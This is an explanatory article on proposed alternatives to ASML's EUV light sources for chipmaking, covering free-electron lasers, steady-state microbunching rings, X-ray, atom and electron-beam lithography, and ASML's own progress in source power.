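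The wavelength is inversely proportional to the square of the electron energy, so a moderate increase in energy shortens it considerably. At about 1.14 billion electronvolts (GeV), the same magnets give roughly 6.7 nm, the wavelength KEK proposes for a later upgrade. Reaching 4.5 nm would take about 1.4 GeV.

The undulator's light is weak at first because the electrons are scattered at random along a bunch about 900 wavelengths long. The waves they emit partly cancel, so N electrons together emit about N times the power of one.

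But the light also acts on the electrons. Some gain energy from the wave and others lose it, depending on their position relative to its peaks. The faster electrons catch up with the slower ones ahead, and the bunch separates into thin slices one wavelength apart, a process called microbunching. The electrons in these slices radiate in step, so their waves add up coherently, and N electrons emit up to N² times the power of one. The stronger light sharpens the slices, which strengthens the light further, so its power grows exponentially along the undulator.

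Growth ends at saturation, when the electrons' energies differ so much that the slices smear out. By then the electrons have also lost energy, which lengthens the wavelength they emit. KEK compensates by weakening the magnets by 4% along the undulator, since a smaller K offsets a smaller γ. In its simulation, each bunch then produces 109.4 microjoules of EUV light.

### Recovering the energy of the beam

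Those 109.4 microjoules are about 0.23% of the energy in the bunch. A 10-milliampere beam at 800 MeV carries 8 MW, and a simple accelerator would have to supply that power and then discard nearly all of it.

An energy-recovery linac (ERL) sends the used electrons back through the same cavities half a microwave cycle later, when the field pushes against them. The electrons return their energy to the field, which accelerates the next bunches. In KEK's design, they leave at almost the energy they had on entering the main accelerator, about 11 MeV. At 10 milliamperes, the beam dump, the block that stops the electrons, absorbs about 100 kW instead of the 8 MW it would absorb without energy recovery. Electrons at this low energy also produce little or no radioactive material in the dump, a clear advantage next to a chip factory.

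The American physicist Maury Tigner proposed energy recovery in 1965, according to *The Development of Energy-Recovery Linacs* by Adolphsen, Andre and colleagues (2022). Superconducting cavities made it practical, because copper ones lose too much of the recovered energy as heat.

Recovering the beam's energy is difficult because the undulator leaves the beam in worse condition. In KEK's simulation, the electrons' energy spread grows from 0.1% to 0.34%, or 2.7 MeV. If the spread were still 2.7 MeV when the beam had slowed to 11 MeV, it would equal a quarter of the remaining energy, and magnets could hardly keep the beam together. The return path therefore has to stretch and reshape the bunches before they slow down. *Phase-Stable Self-Modulation for GHz Continuous-Wave Ultrafast X-Ray Free-Electron Lasers* (2026) simulates this for a different machine, in which the electrons reach the dump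 at 15 MeV with a spread of 3% and the accelerator recovers about 99% of their energy.

KEK's simulation gives 17.8 kW of EUV light at a beam current of 9.75 milliamperes. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the source could supply ten scanners with more than 1 kW each, which leaves room to lose roughly 40% of the light on the way. Doubling the number of electron bunches per second would give 35.5 kW. The researchers say further simulations must cover various errors and beam effects they left out, so a real machine might produce less. By 2023, KEK had tested laser emission and energy recovery only separately, on a much smaller accelerator.

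*High-power beyond extreme ultraviolet FEL radiation with flexible polarization at SHINE* (2026), a study of light with wavelengths below 13.5 nm, argues that an accelerator without energy recovery could also reach the kilowatt level. Such a machine would use fewer electron bunches and draw more light from each.

### One accelerator for many scanners

An accelerator of this kind is too expensive and too large to serve a single scanner. In 2013, concern about delays to ASML's plasma source prompted several studies of accelerators as a replacement, according to *Brighter, Sustainable Light Sources for Moore's Law* (Hosler, 2024). ASML, KEK, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and a group of American national laboratories took part. Their designs differed, but the groups agreed that one accelerator would have to feed many scanners.

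Chipmakers considered a shared source too risky. They prefer to add capacity one self-contained tool at a time, and they did not yet know whether EUV would work in production. TSMC showed that it did when it brought EUV into volume production in 2019. The concern about adding capacity remains, because a shared source still ties many scanners to one installation.

xLight wants to sell light as a utility, much as a factory receives water or gas from a central plant. Its accelerator would stand outside the chip factory, and the light would enter from below the cleanroom. xLight's *Applying FEL Technologies To Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes splitting both the electron beam and the light. Splitting the electrons lets the operator set power and polarisation separately for each scanner, and splitting the light lets several lasers serve the same group of scanners. Each site would have two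 identical lasers, either of which could supply every scanner while the other is down for maintenance.

xLight's figure for the number of scanners has changed. Nguyen (2024), in *High-average-power ERL FEL for EUV Lithography*, gives up to 20 scanners with 2 kW each, and xLight's *EUV Lithography Explained* also promises up to 20 ASML systems. The company's 2025 article, by Black and colleagues, describes eight High-NA scanners at the same power. Kelez, in *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, a set of slides for a workshop at KEK, shows six ordinary and four High-NA scanners on one laser. Kelez is xLight's chief executive. In June 2026, Converge Digest's *xLight Lands $150M CHIPS Award for EUV Laser* (2026) reported up to 16, while xLight's *Utility-Scale Light For The Whole Fab* gives both 16 and 12.

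Even if no light were lost on the way, twenty scanners at 2 kW each would need 40 kW, more than twice the output of KEK's simulated source. Eight would need 16 kW, which that source could only just supply.

Laser light also brings two problems that plasma light largely avoids. One is that an FEL's pulses vary in energy. According to Nguyen's slides, each point on the wafer receives about 10,000 pulses during a 5-millisecond exposure. If the variation is random, averaging over that many pulses reduces it a hundredfold, for example from 10% to 0.1%.

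The other problem is speckle, the grainy pattern that appears when coherent light waves interfere. An FEL's waves stay in step over only about a micrometre. The small mirrors in a scanner's illuminator already delay parts of the beam by more than ten micrometres relative to each other, so most of the speckle averages out. Levinson agrees that speckle should not seriously harm the image. The analysis Nguyen cites is by Chris Anderson, an xLight employee, and a test on a scanner would be stronger evidence.

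### Polarised light and shorter wavelengths

Apart from power, xLight's main argument is that it can control the light's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. A scanner prints fine lines by making two beams interfere on the wafer. The beams' fields can cancel completely in the dark areas if both are parallel to the lines, but only partly if they lie in the plane of the two beams, because they are then tilted relative to each other.

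The loss of contrast grows with the angle between the beams. At the edge of a High-NA scanner's aperture, the beams meet at about 67°, and the contrast of the second polarisation falls to 40%. Plasma light is an equal mixture of both polarisations, so its contrast there is about 70%, compared with 89% in an ordinary EUV scanner. Light with the right polarisation would restore full contrast. KEK's design includes undulators that can change the polarisation to suit the pattern.

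Kelez claims that polarised light could reduce the smallest printable feature from 9.5 nm to 6.8 nm at the current wavelength. If both figures are for High-NA, k₁ in the Rayleigh formula would fall from about 0.39 to 0.28. A value of 0.28 is physically possible but close to the limit of 0.25, where small errors in focus or dose easily spoil the pattern.

An FEL also emits a narrower range of wavelengths than a plasma source. Levinson says this would help phase-shifting masks, which sharpen an image by delaying some of the light by a set fraction of a wavelength. The delay varies by ±18° with a plasma source and by less than a third of that with an FEL.

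xLight proposes moving to wavelengths below 13.5 nm in the longer term. Tin plasma cannot be tuned to reach them because its useful light comes from fixed atomic transitions. A plasma source at 6.7 nm would need another element, probably gadolinium, whereas an FEL would mainly need higher-energy electrons. *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography* (Nguyen, 2026), a conference poster, lists 6.x and 4.5 nm as targets, and *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026) reports a company claim of 2 nm. The poster's abstract describes simulations and conceptual analyses, and the conference does not expect a written paper to follow.

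Shorter wavelengths make the shortage of photons worse. A photon at 4.5 nm carries three times the energy of one at 13.5 nm, so the same dose contains a third as many photons. Gabor argues that wavelengths of 2.5 to 4.5 nm could still reduce random errors, because the image would have sharper edges. The molybdenum-silicon mirror coatings in today's scanners reflect light around 13.5 nm, so a factory that retuned its laser to these shorter wavelengths would also need scanners with new mirrors.

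### A prototype in 2028 and a role as ASML's supplier

xLight is building its prototype at the Albany NanoTech Complex, a research centre in New York State, with federal support that NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) confirmed in June 2026. It plans to start using the machine in 2028, first with current EUV scanners and then for research at shorter wavelengths, according to an earlier statement by NIST, the US standards agency. xLight's *Building the world's most powerful lasers* is more specific and says the prototype will be connected to an ASML scanner and running wafers by 2028. Kelez's roadmap also includes three production systems, with work on them under way by 2030.

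That schedule is fast for a machine that must first be proven in a research centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, FELs will probably need a decade or more before they can rival plasma sources in production.

xLight presents itself as a potential partner for ASML, though news reports often present it as a challenger, and Dina's headline calls the project a bet to break ASML's monopoly. "Partner with ASML" is the first line on one of Kelez's slides. 陳's *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕* reports that xLight does not plan to build complete scanners. It wants to supply a light source to replace the one made by ASML's subsidiary Cymer. In August 2026, Liang's *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* reported that xLight was seeking an agreement with ASML.

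ASML has been cautious about FELs. It studied and rejected an earlier FEL design, according to Bits&Chips' *Ousted Intel CEO Gelsinger joins alternative EUV source technology developer*. *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (Van Gerven, 2025) describes ASML's help for xLight as basic support. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has confirmed that ASML and xLight are working together on a technical demonstration but called it a long journey, 陳 reports. According to a JPMorgan note cited by Tom's Hardware, ASML sees no reason to adopt FELs, given the progress of its plasma source.

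xLight needs more from ASML than permission to connect a beam. ASML designed its scanners around a built-in source, and its software coordinates the light with the moving stages. Kelez's chart of productivity against source power also carries the label "Requires Upgrade", which suggests that today's scanners could not use all the extra light without changes.

If the laser works and ASML accepts it, ASML would lose sales of a component that 陳 puts at about 15% of a scanner's material cost, but it would keep its monopoly on the complete scanner. More light per scanner might strengthen ASML's position, because each machine would print more wafers and be worth more to its buyer.

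## The case for building lithography tools without ASML

xLight's laser would feed scanners that ASML builds. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy those scanners, so Chinese accelerator researchers are designing light sources for scanners that China would have to build itself. The American start-up Substrate is developing a complete X-ray tool, which it plans to use in its own chip factories. A few other developers want to write patterns with atoms or electrons.

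### How steady-state microbunching works

The best-known Chinese proposal is steady-state microbunching (SSMB), which would make electrons in a storage ring emit strong, coherent light continuously. A storage ring is a loop of magnets in which the same electrons can circulate for billions of laps, emitting light on each one, and the machine only has to replace the energy they lose. But the electrons travel in bunches millimetres long, so they emit EUV light out of step. An FEL solves this by separating each bunch into thin slices, but each bunch passes through the undulator only once. In SSMB, the slices would last from lap to lap.

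An ordinary ring holds its bunches together with radio waves, which give early and late electrons different amounts of energy so that they drift back towards the middle of the bunch. SSMB uses a laser instead. The laser light travels with the electrons through an undulator and raises or lowers each electron's energy, depending on the electron's position on the light wave. Electrons of different energies take slightly different times to go round the ring, so they gather at regular points on the wave, about a micrometre apart. In the Berlin ring where researchers tested the idea, ordinary bunches are about 60 cm apart, according to Adlershof's *Small powerhouses for very special light*.

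The microbunches must also be much shorter than the light they emit. If the electrons in a microbunch follow a bell curve of width σ, the share of them that effectively radiates in step at wavelength λ is:

b = e^(−2π²σ²/λ²)

The coherent power is proportional to b². At 13.5 nm, a width of 3 nm gives b of about 0.38, while a width of 10 nm gives 0.00002. An EUV source therefore needs structure a few nanometres long in a beam that travels tens of metres per lap.

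### What the Berlin experiments showed

Daniel Ratner and Alexander Chao of Stanford University proposed SSMB in 2010, according to Asia Times' *China sets out to develop EUV lithographic 'cannon'* (2023). Tsinghua University in Beijing and two German institutes then tested it at the Metrology Light Source, a storage ring in Berlin, and published the result in *Nature* in 2021. Adlershof's *Experiment reveals new options for synchrotron light sources* reports that a single laser pulse changed the electrons' energies. One lap later, the millimetre-long bunches had split into microbunches about 1 micrometre long, which emitted coherent light.

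The experiment showed that a whole ring can turn the pattern a laser imprints on electrons into microbunches. It did not demonstrate a steady state, because the laser acted on the electrons only once. It also did not produce EUV light. The laser's wavelength was 1,064 nm, almost 80 times that of EUV, and the microbunches were far too long to emit coherently at 13.5 nm.

A second series of experiments began in 2025 with a laser that acts on every lap for up to 1,000 consecutive laps, which take 0.16 milliseconds. Kruschinski, Grossman and colleagues report in *Quasi-Steady-State Microbunching from Multi-Turn Laser Modulation at the Metrology Light Source* that coherent light was very weak after one laser pulse, peaked after three and then rose and fell slightly. Their simulation had predicted roughly this pattern for electrons oscillating inside microbunches.

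The ring still emitted strong coherent light after 1,000 laps, which the researchers consider a possible sign that the electrons had settled into a quasi-steady state. However, the light was stronger than the simulation predicted, the researchers have not yet shown how the timing between laser and electrons affects it, and the detector can measure it only after the laser has stopped. The steady state in the scheme's name is therefore plausible but unproven, even in the infrared.

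### Designs for a ring that emits EUV

The Tsinghua group's latest design is theoretical. In *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source*, Deng, Chao and colleagues (2026) explain why earlier versions fell short. Gentle laser focusing produces microbunches no shorter than 50 to 100 nm. Strong focusing could produce nanometre-long microbunches but would need about 1 GW of laser power, while the best optical cavities, which build up light between mirrors, store about 1 MW.

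The proposed solution keeps the microbunches about 250 nm long around most of the ring and creates finer structure only where the electrons emit EUV. A set of magnets first stretches each microbunch, which sorts its electrons by energy. A laser then adds a ripple to those energies, and weaker magnets turn the ripple into a density pattern that repeats at 1/76 of the laser's wavelength, or about 13.5 nm. After the electrons emit their light, another laser and more magnets reverse these steps. The calculated output is 1 kW from a 600 MeV beam, and the lasers need only 1 MW, which cavities can nearly provide.

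Reversing the steps accurately enough is one of the main difficulties, because any error heats the beam a little on every lap. Deng (2025), in *Stochastic Cooling Enhanced Steady-State Microbunching*, gives a general limit for rings that undo a laser's imprint in this way:

σ ≤ (λ/π) × √(2/N)

Here σ is the typical error in an electron's position between the two lasers, λ is the wavelength of the emitted light, and N is the number of laps the beam takes to settle after a disturbance. Deng applies this limit to a ring 50 m around that would emit 0.5 kW at 100 nm, a much easier wavelength than 13.5 nm. Its beam settles in about 30,000 laps, so σ must stay below roughly 0.26 nm. With the same settling time, a ring emitting at 13.5 nm would have to keep σ below about 0.035 nm, less than the width of an atom.

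Faster settling relaxes this limit, so the 1 kW design includes 52 m of wigglers, strong magnets that make the electrons radiate away unwanted motion. The wigglers would emit 97 kW of waste radiation, almost 100 times the EUV output. Deng and colleagues also say that they need further studies to justify the assumed beam quality and that synchronizing the lasers with the electrons is a critical problem.

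*Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by Zhangjiang Laboratory in Shanghai, describes a ring 173 m around that stores ordinary bunches and creates microbunches only in a side line. After every 53 laps, a fast magnet called a kicker diverts each bunch into the side line, where a laser and magnets create microbunches that emit EUV. The side line then undoes most of these changes to the bunch, which returns to the ring to recover.

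The Shanghai design prepares the microbunches with a laser, so it needs an undulator of only 4 m. An older idea, simply putting an FEL's undulator in a storage ring, requires a very long one because stored electrons have a relatively wide spread of energies, which makes the light build up slowly.

In simulation, the side line emits 227 W, or about 200 W once the researchers allow for electrons scattering off one another. That is double their target of 100 W, but the simulation does not yet include the effect of the emitted light on the electrons. The researchers also have not finished designing the kicker, which must divert each bunch almost 33,000 times a second.

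For comparison, ASML's early NXE:3400 scanners had 125 to 150 W sources, which Tom's Hardware says was far from enough for high-volume production. A 200 W source would be unattractive to a chipmaker that can buy from ASML, but more useful to one that cannot.

### Shanghai's free-electron-laser designs

Other Shanghai researchers are trying to make an FEL smaller. KEK's design needs an 800 MeV beam and a main accelerator 130 m long. *Cavity-based compact light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an FEL that needs only a 331 MeV beam.

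The design uses harmonics to reduce the electron energy it needs. An undulator also produces light at whole-number fractions of its main wavelength, so if the main wavelength is 40.5 nm, the third harmonic is 13.5 nm. For a given undulator, using the nth harmonic reduces the required energy by a factor of √n, so the third harmonic requires about 58% of the energy needed to produce the same light at the main wavelength. The design reduces the energy further by using an undulator with a short magnet period of 16 mm.

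The harmonic is normally weaker than the main wavelength. To strengthen it, the design places the undulator between two mirrors that reflect 13.5 nm light but almost none at 40.5 nm. The mirrors send some of the EUV light back to meet the next electron bunch, while about 72% escapes through a hole in one of them. In the simulation, the output settles at 15.6 microjoules per pulse after about six round trips. At 130 million pulses a second, that is about 2 kW.

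The smaller accelerator does not remove the hardest requirements. The design still needs an energy-recovery linac with a beam current of 10 milliamperes, as KEK's does, and it adds mirrors inside the laser. At the stated output, about 790 W of EUV light would strike the mirror with the hole. If that mirror reflects 70%, it must absorb nearly 240 W without distorting or losing its coating. He and colleagues calculate that single pulses are too weak to damage the mirror, but this does not rule out damage from steady heating.

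*High-power beyond extreme ultraviolet FEL radiation with flexible polarization at SHINE* simulates producing light at wavelengths between 6 and 7 nm with the planned beam of SHINE, an X-ray research facility under construction in Shanghai. The simulated power is 0.6 to 0.8 kW with the basic set-up, and adjusting the magnets along the undulator raises it to as much as 1.6 kW. These figures assume a million pulses a second. A similar accelerator at SLAC, an American laboratory, has so far produced high-quality beams at up to 100,000 pulses a second. At that rate, SHINE's maximum would be about 160 W.

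SHINE would be an expensive light source for a chip factory. Its 4.5 GeV beam would carry 450 kW at the assumed pulse rate, and less than 0.4% of that would become useful light. The researchers present it as a place to test sources before anyone designs an industrial one.

| Project | Wavelength | Average power | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin SSMB experiments | 1,064 nm | Not a power test | Experiment |
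| Tsinghua, 50 m ring | 100 nm | 0.5 kW | Theory |
| Tsinghua, 600 MeV ring | 13.5 nm | 1 kW | Theory |
| Zhangjiang ring with side line | 13.3 nm | 0.2 kW | Simulation |
| Compact FEL with mirrors | 13.5 nm | 2 kW | Simulation |
| SHINE | 6 to 7 nm | 0.6 to 1.6 kW | Simulation for a facility under construction |

### Whether China is building an EUV accelerator

In a 2021 article on the Berlin experiment, Tsinghua University said the team hoped to build a dedicated EUV ring in Beijing within five to six years if it received funding. A German member of the team said a source for EUV lithography near Beijing was already being planned.

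In September 2023, articles and videos about an SSMB "lithographic cannon" spread widely on the Chinese internet. According to Asia Times, they claimed its light would be several times as powerful as ASML's. The latest Tsinghua calculation gives 1 kW, which only matches the plasma source ASML demonstrated in 2025. Some commentators argued that China could build a lithography factory around an accelerator even if it could not build a lithography machine. Land and labour may be easier for China to supply than a compact light source, but an accelerator of any size replaces only the light source in a lithography machine.

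Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology... Promoting Localization Amid US Sanctions* cited a South China Morning Post report that China was pushing for such a factory in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Yicai Global's *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine Plant* reported that a photograph said to show the plant was actually of the High Energy Photon Source, a research synchrotron in another district.

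An article reposted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence forum, says Tsinghua is leading construction of a national research facility called SSMB-EUV. This is weak counter-evidence, and there appears to be no official announcement of funding or a start of construction. The 2026 Tsinghua paper also presents its ring as an example and leaves basic questions about the beam open.

Shanghai funds research on the Zhangjiang ring through its major-project programme, and Lu and colleagues describe their work as a step towards the technical design stage. China is therefore paying for design work on EUV accelerators, but has not confirmed that it is building one for lithography.

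### X-ray lithography before Substrate

Substrate, based in San Francisco, is reviving X-ray lithography, which chipmakers abandoned. X-rays have wavelengths between about 0.01 and 10 nm, so they can in principle print finer features than EUV, but almost no material bends or reflects them well.

Early X-ray lithography mostly avoided optics. A mask sat just above the wafer, and X-rays from a distant source cast its shadow onto the resist. The mask had to carry the pattern at its final size, like a nanoimprint template, on a membrane thin enough for X-rays to pass through. Diffraction blurred the shadow's edges by very roughly the square root of the wavelength times the gap. With a wavelength of 1 nm and a gap of 10 micrometres, the blur is about 100 nm. Reducing it to 12 nm would require a gap of about 0.14 micrometres, so narrow that a small particle could damage the mask.

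*How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the first working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and that IBM used it to build chips in the 1990s. But lithography with longer wavelengths was cheaper and kept improving, so chipmakers had no need to solve the problems of X-ray optics or pay for the large accelerators that supplied the light. Substrate argues that EUV has become so expensive that X-ray lithography can now be the cheaper option.

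### What Substrate claims to have printed

Substrate announced its technology in October 2025, after raising $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Hutcheson (2025) in *The Chip Insider*. According to TrendForce, the company says it has demonstrated its system at American national laboratories, and its chief executive, James Proud, claims it can make chips at the 2 nm node.

Patel and colleagues, analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote the most detailed assessment of these claims. The firm has worked with Substrate since 2022, though it says the staff who did the technical analysis had no access to confidential information.

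Substrate is best known for claiming that it can print features 12 nm wide. Its published image shows 12 nm lines separated by 24 nm gaps, a pitch of 36 nm. Ordinary EUV scanners can print a pitch of about 28 nm in one exposure, and processors at the 2 nm node and beyond need a pitch of roughly 20 to 22 nm. The image therefore does not show that Substrate can pack lines more densely than ASML's scanners can, although Substrate may not have been aiming for the smallest pitch.

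Other parts of the images are stronger evidence. The ends of the lines are only 13 nm apart, which is hard to achieve in a single exposure. Substrate also printed irregularly placed holes 12 nm across, with centres as little as 30 nm apart. Patel and colleagues consider these comparable to the results of High-NA EUV. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators* says the tool can outperform ordinary EUV scanners on some measures, assuming the images come from a laboratory rather than a simulation.

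The company also claims that the average width of its features varies by only 0.25 nm across a wafer, compared with 0.7 nm for ASML's NXE:3800E. Such uniformity would help the transistors behave alike. Patel and colleagues call the figure exceptional but note that it is finer than chipmakers can normally measure. Outsiders cannot judge it without the raw measurements or the method.

Substrate's figure for overlay is less impressive. The company claims an error of 1.6 nm or less, while ASML achieves about 0.9 nm even when different machines print successive layers. As a rule of thumb, the error should be no more than a tenth of the feature size, or 1.2 nm for a 12 nm line. By that measure, Substrate's tool is not yet accurate enough for the critical layers it is meant to print.

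### What Substrate has not disclosed

Substrate has published almost nothing about how its tool works, which Patel and colleagues say is to prevent theft of trade secrets. Even the size of the accelerator is unclear. Patel and colleagues describe light sources on the scale of an entire chip factory, whereas 莊's *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一* describes a compact accelerator built into the lithography tool. The size would greatly affect how many tools a factory could install and what happens when an accelerator stops.

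Specialists also worry about what X-rays do to a wafer. Exposure would be even more random than with EUV, and the photons would release more energetic electrons, which travel further through the resist and blur the pattern. X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage the thin insulating layers in transistors below, so Patel and colleagues expect exposures above them to need very careful control. 莊 adds that Substrate must develop new resists, masks and optical materials, because those made for EUV will not work.

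A sharp single exposure might not replace multiple patterning on every layer either. The side-wall method sets line widths by depositing a film, which can give smoother edges than any exposure. Patel and colleagues point out that a chipmaker might keep using it for that reason alone.

Substrate plans to use its machines in its own American factories and make chips for other companies, in competition with TSMC. This way, it doesn't have to persuade established chipmakers to change their production lines. However, it also has to develop the hundreds of steps besides lithography in an advanced process. Even if it succeeded, other chipmakers would still have to buy EUV scanners from ASML.

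In Patel and colleagues' most favourable schedule, Substrate takes two years to develop a process, customers take a year to design chips, and increasing production takes another year. Volume production would then begin at about the end of the decade. 莊 reported in May 2026 that experts expected it to take at least five more years, and Howells (2026), in *From the editor's desk*, says it could take a decade or more.

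莊's article still gave the figures of 12 nm and 0.25 nm that Substrate announced at its launch, and no later results appear to be public. A working circuit would be much stronger evidence than further images of lines and holes. Another American start-up, Inversion Semiconductor, is also pursuing X-ray lithography with a particle accelerator (Li, 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*).

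### Writing with atoms and electrons

Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company, is developing a method that uses helium atoms. Moving atoms behave as waves, and helium's wavelength at room temperature is less than 0.1 nm, so diffraction hardly limits how fine the pattern can be. Each atom carries about 20 eV of extra internal energy, which it releases when it touches the resist. The atoms cannot pass through solid material, so the mask is a thin membrane with holes placed to make the waves passing through them combine into the desired pattern on the wafer. Making these masks and producing a beam intense enough for volume production remain difficult, and the method is at a much earlier stage than EUV or nanoimprint.

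Electron beams are far more mature. They already write the masks for scanners and the master templates for nanoimprint, and they can draw a pattern on a wafer without a mask. But they are slow, as Mitchell Hsing, founder of the small-factory start-up InchFab, points out in TechRadar's *American startup thinks small wafers could break the semiconductor industry*.

A single electron beam of 10 nanoamperes would take roughly 41 days to pattern a 300 mm wafer. The wafer has an area of about 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the beam must deliver about 0.035 coulombs. Writing 100 wafers an hour would require a current of about 1 milliampere, 100,000 times higher. A single beam cannot carry that current and stay sharp, because its electrons repel each other.

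Multi-column machines divide the current among many beams, each with its own lenses, which write different parts of the wafer at once. The machines have to keep all the beams aligned and supply each with its part of the pattern. The design can be worthwhile for small batches or for chips that each need a different pattern, because the cost of a mask would be hard to recover.

A Russian start-up appears to be trying a similar approach with multiple cathodes. It claims it could expose a wafer in five minutes instead of two weeks, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*. It has built and tested the multi-cathode part, but not the full machine. Even at five minutes a wafer, the machine would expose only 12 wafers an hour, compared with the 220 ASML quotes for its main EUV scanner.

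## The case that ASML's position will hold

ASML quotes 220 wafers an hour for its main EUV scanner, but that figure will change, and a challenger will have to match whatever scanner ASML is selling when the challenger enters the market. It will also have to persuade chipmakers to change the masks, resists and processes they have spent years fitting to ASML's machines.

### From less than 10 watts to 1,000

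For years the light source was the weakest part of EUV. Its power started below 10 W and later stalled at 80 W while the team was trying to pass 200 W, as Wolff Zatezalo recounts in *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (2021), an article on ASML's website.

A source's power is the EUV energy it produces from each tin droplet multiplied by the number of droplets per second. ASML engineer Alex Schafgans recalls struggling for nearly a month to reach one millijoule (mJ) per droplet, then hearing from a supervisor that the team needed five. At 50,000 droplets a second, 5 mJ per droplet gives 250 W.

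ASML began shipping 250 W sources at the end of 2017, according to *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), a presentation by an ASML engineer. The laser delivered 21.5 kW to the droplets. About 6% of that, or 1.3 kW, became light of the right wavelength, and 250 W reached the scanner.

The next source passed 500 W. Hummler (2024), who was ASML's lead engineer for the source, says in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* that it lets the NXE:3800E process 60 more wafers an hour. Hummler attributes the extra power to a stronger laser and better droplet generators, collectors and plasma controls. The 600 W figure comes from reporters. Van Gerven (2026) says in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that ASML's 600 W sources are attached to High-NA scanners.

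In February 2026 ASML announced that its EUV light source had reached 1,000 W. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, told Reuters that the system met "all the same requirements that you could see at a customer", according to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026). He saw a reasonably clear path to 1,500 W and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000 W. In the same report Teun van Gogh, who runs ASML's main EUV product line, said the company was targeting about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade.

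| Scanner | Year | Source power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 2013 | 80 W | – |
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 250 W | 125 |
| NXE:3800E | 2025, at full specification | over 500 W | 220 |
| NXE:4000F | 2027, planned | – | over 250 |
| NXE:4200G | 2029, planned | – | over 280 |
| Later model | about 2030, planned | 1,000 W | 330 |

The planned models in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech, plans to increase speed*.

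ASML's earlier demonstrations suggest how long it might take to turn its 1,000 W tests into a product. In 2019 Fomenkov reported 500 W on a development system, but only in 15-millisecond bursts, with the source on 3% of the time. He said in the same presentation that a product usually follows a research demonstration by about two years, but the 500 W source took more than four. ASML ran the 1,000 W tests in 2025, so a similar wait would end around 2030. That makes ASML's target plausible but leaves little room for delay.

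### Where the extra light comes from

Van Gerven reports that the 600 W source uses 60,000 droplets a second, which works out to 10 mJ per droplet. The 1,000 W source uses about 100,000 a second, also at 10 mJ each. On these figures, the whole increase in power comes from hitting more droplets each second, although other accounts put today's rate at 50,000.

Hitting more droplets per second is difficult because each burst of plasma disturbs the droplets behind it, so they must stay well apart. At the droplet speed Fomenkov gives, 80 metres a second, droplets are 1.6 mm apart at a rate of 50,000 a second and only 0.8 mm apart at 100,000. Keeping them 1.6 mm apart at the higher rate would mean doubling their speed, which takes higher pressure behind the molten tin. By 2019 ASML had achieved a spacing of 1.5 mm at 80,000 a second.

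The new source also fires three laser pulses at each droplet instead of two. According to Tom's Hardware, the added pulse thins out the flattened droplet before the main pulse hits it.

Accounts differ on how much work remains. Van Gerven reports that an ASML spokesperson confirmed there were no more obstacles to industrialising the source. In heise online's *EUV Lithography*, a spokesperson called the tests a research milestone, not a commercial one, and said that the scanner must also change to withstand the higher power and move its masks faster. According to Tom's Hardware, new resists and pellicles, the thin membranes that protect masks from particles, are also needed. The light source may therefore be ready before the scanner, resists and pellicles are.

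### A target that moves

xLight's plan shows what ASML's progress does to a challenger. Its promise of 2 kW per scanner is four times the power of a 500 W source, but only twice that of the source ASML plans for 2030. If ASML later reaches 2,000 W, the advantage in power disappears. Something similar has happened before. SPIE's *Extending extreme-UV lithography technology* discussed FELs as a higher-power alternative when the target for plasma sources was still 250 W.

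Overlay has also improved. ASML's 2019 roadmap listed 2.5 nm for its newest scanner, so Substrate's claimed 1.6 nm would have been excellent then, but Tom's Hardware lists 0.8 nm for the scanner due in 2027.

Some analysts think source power will soon stop limiting throughput. Van Gerven wrote in December 2025 that above 1,000 W, stage acceleration and resist sensitivity would be the limits instead. Stage acceleration is a strong argument against brighter sources, because more light cannot move a wafer faster. Resist sensitivity is a weaker one, because a less sensitive resist needs a higher dose and so more light. Exposure time depends on dose divided by power. At 100 mJ/cm², the level Levinson expects doses to approach or exceed, a 1,000 W source exposes a field no faster than a 300 W source does at 30 mJ/cm². ASML's confidence in its roadmap therefore partly assumes that doses will not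 rise too quickly.

If source power stops mattering, van Gerven argues, rival sources will have to beat ASML's on uptime, electricity use or overall cost. According to its annual report, ASML has already cut the energy an EUV scanner uses per wafer pass by 57% since 2018, and aims to cut it by a further 30 to 40% over the next five to ten years. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that an American research project is investigating a different drive laser that could make plasma sources ten times as efficient.

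Black and colleagues reply that the plasma heats and dirties the collector mirror, which limits how powerful the source can become. But as ASML raised the source's power from 80 W to 250 W, the mirror's loss of reflectivity per billion pulses fell from 0.6% to 0.15%, and the time needed to replace the mirror fell from 120 hours to 28. Only long operation in factories will show whether this trend continues at 1,000 W.

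### What chipmakers have built around the scanner

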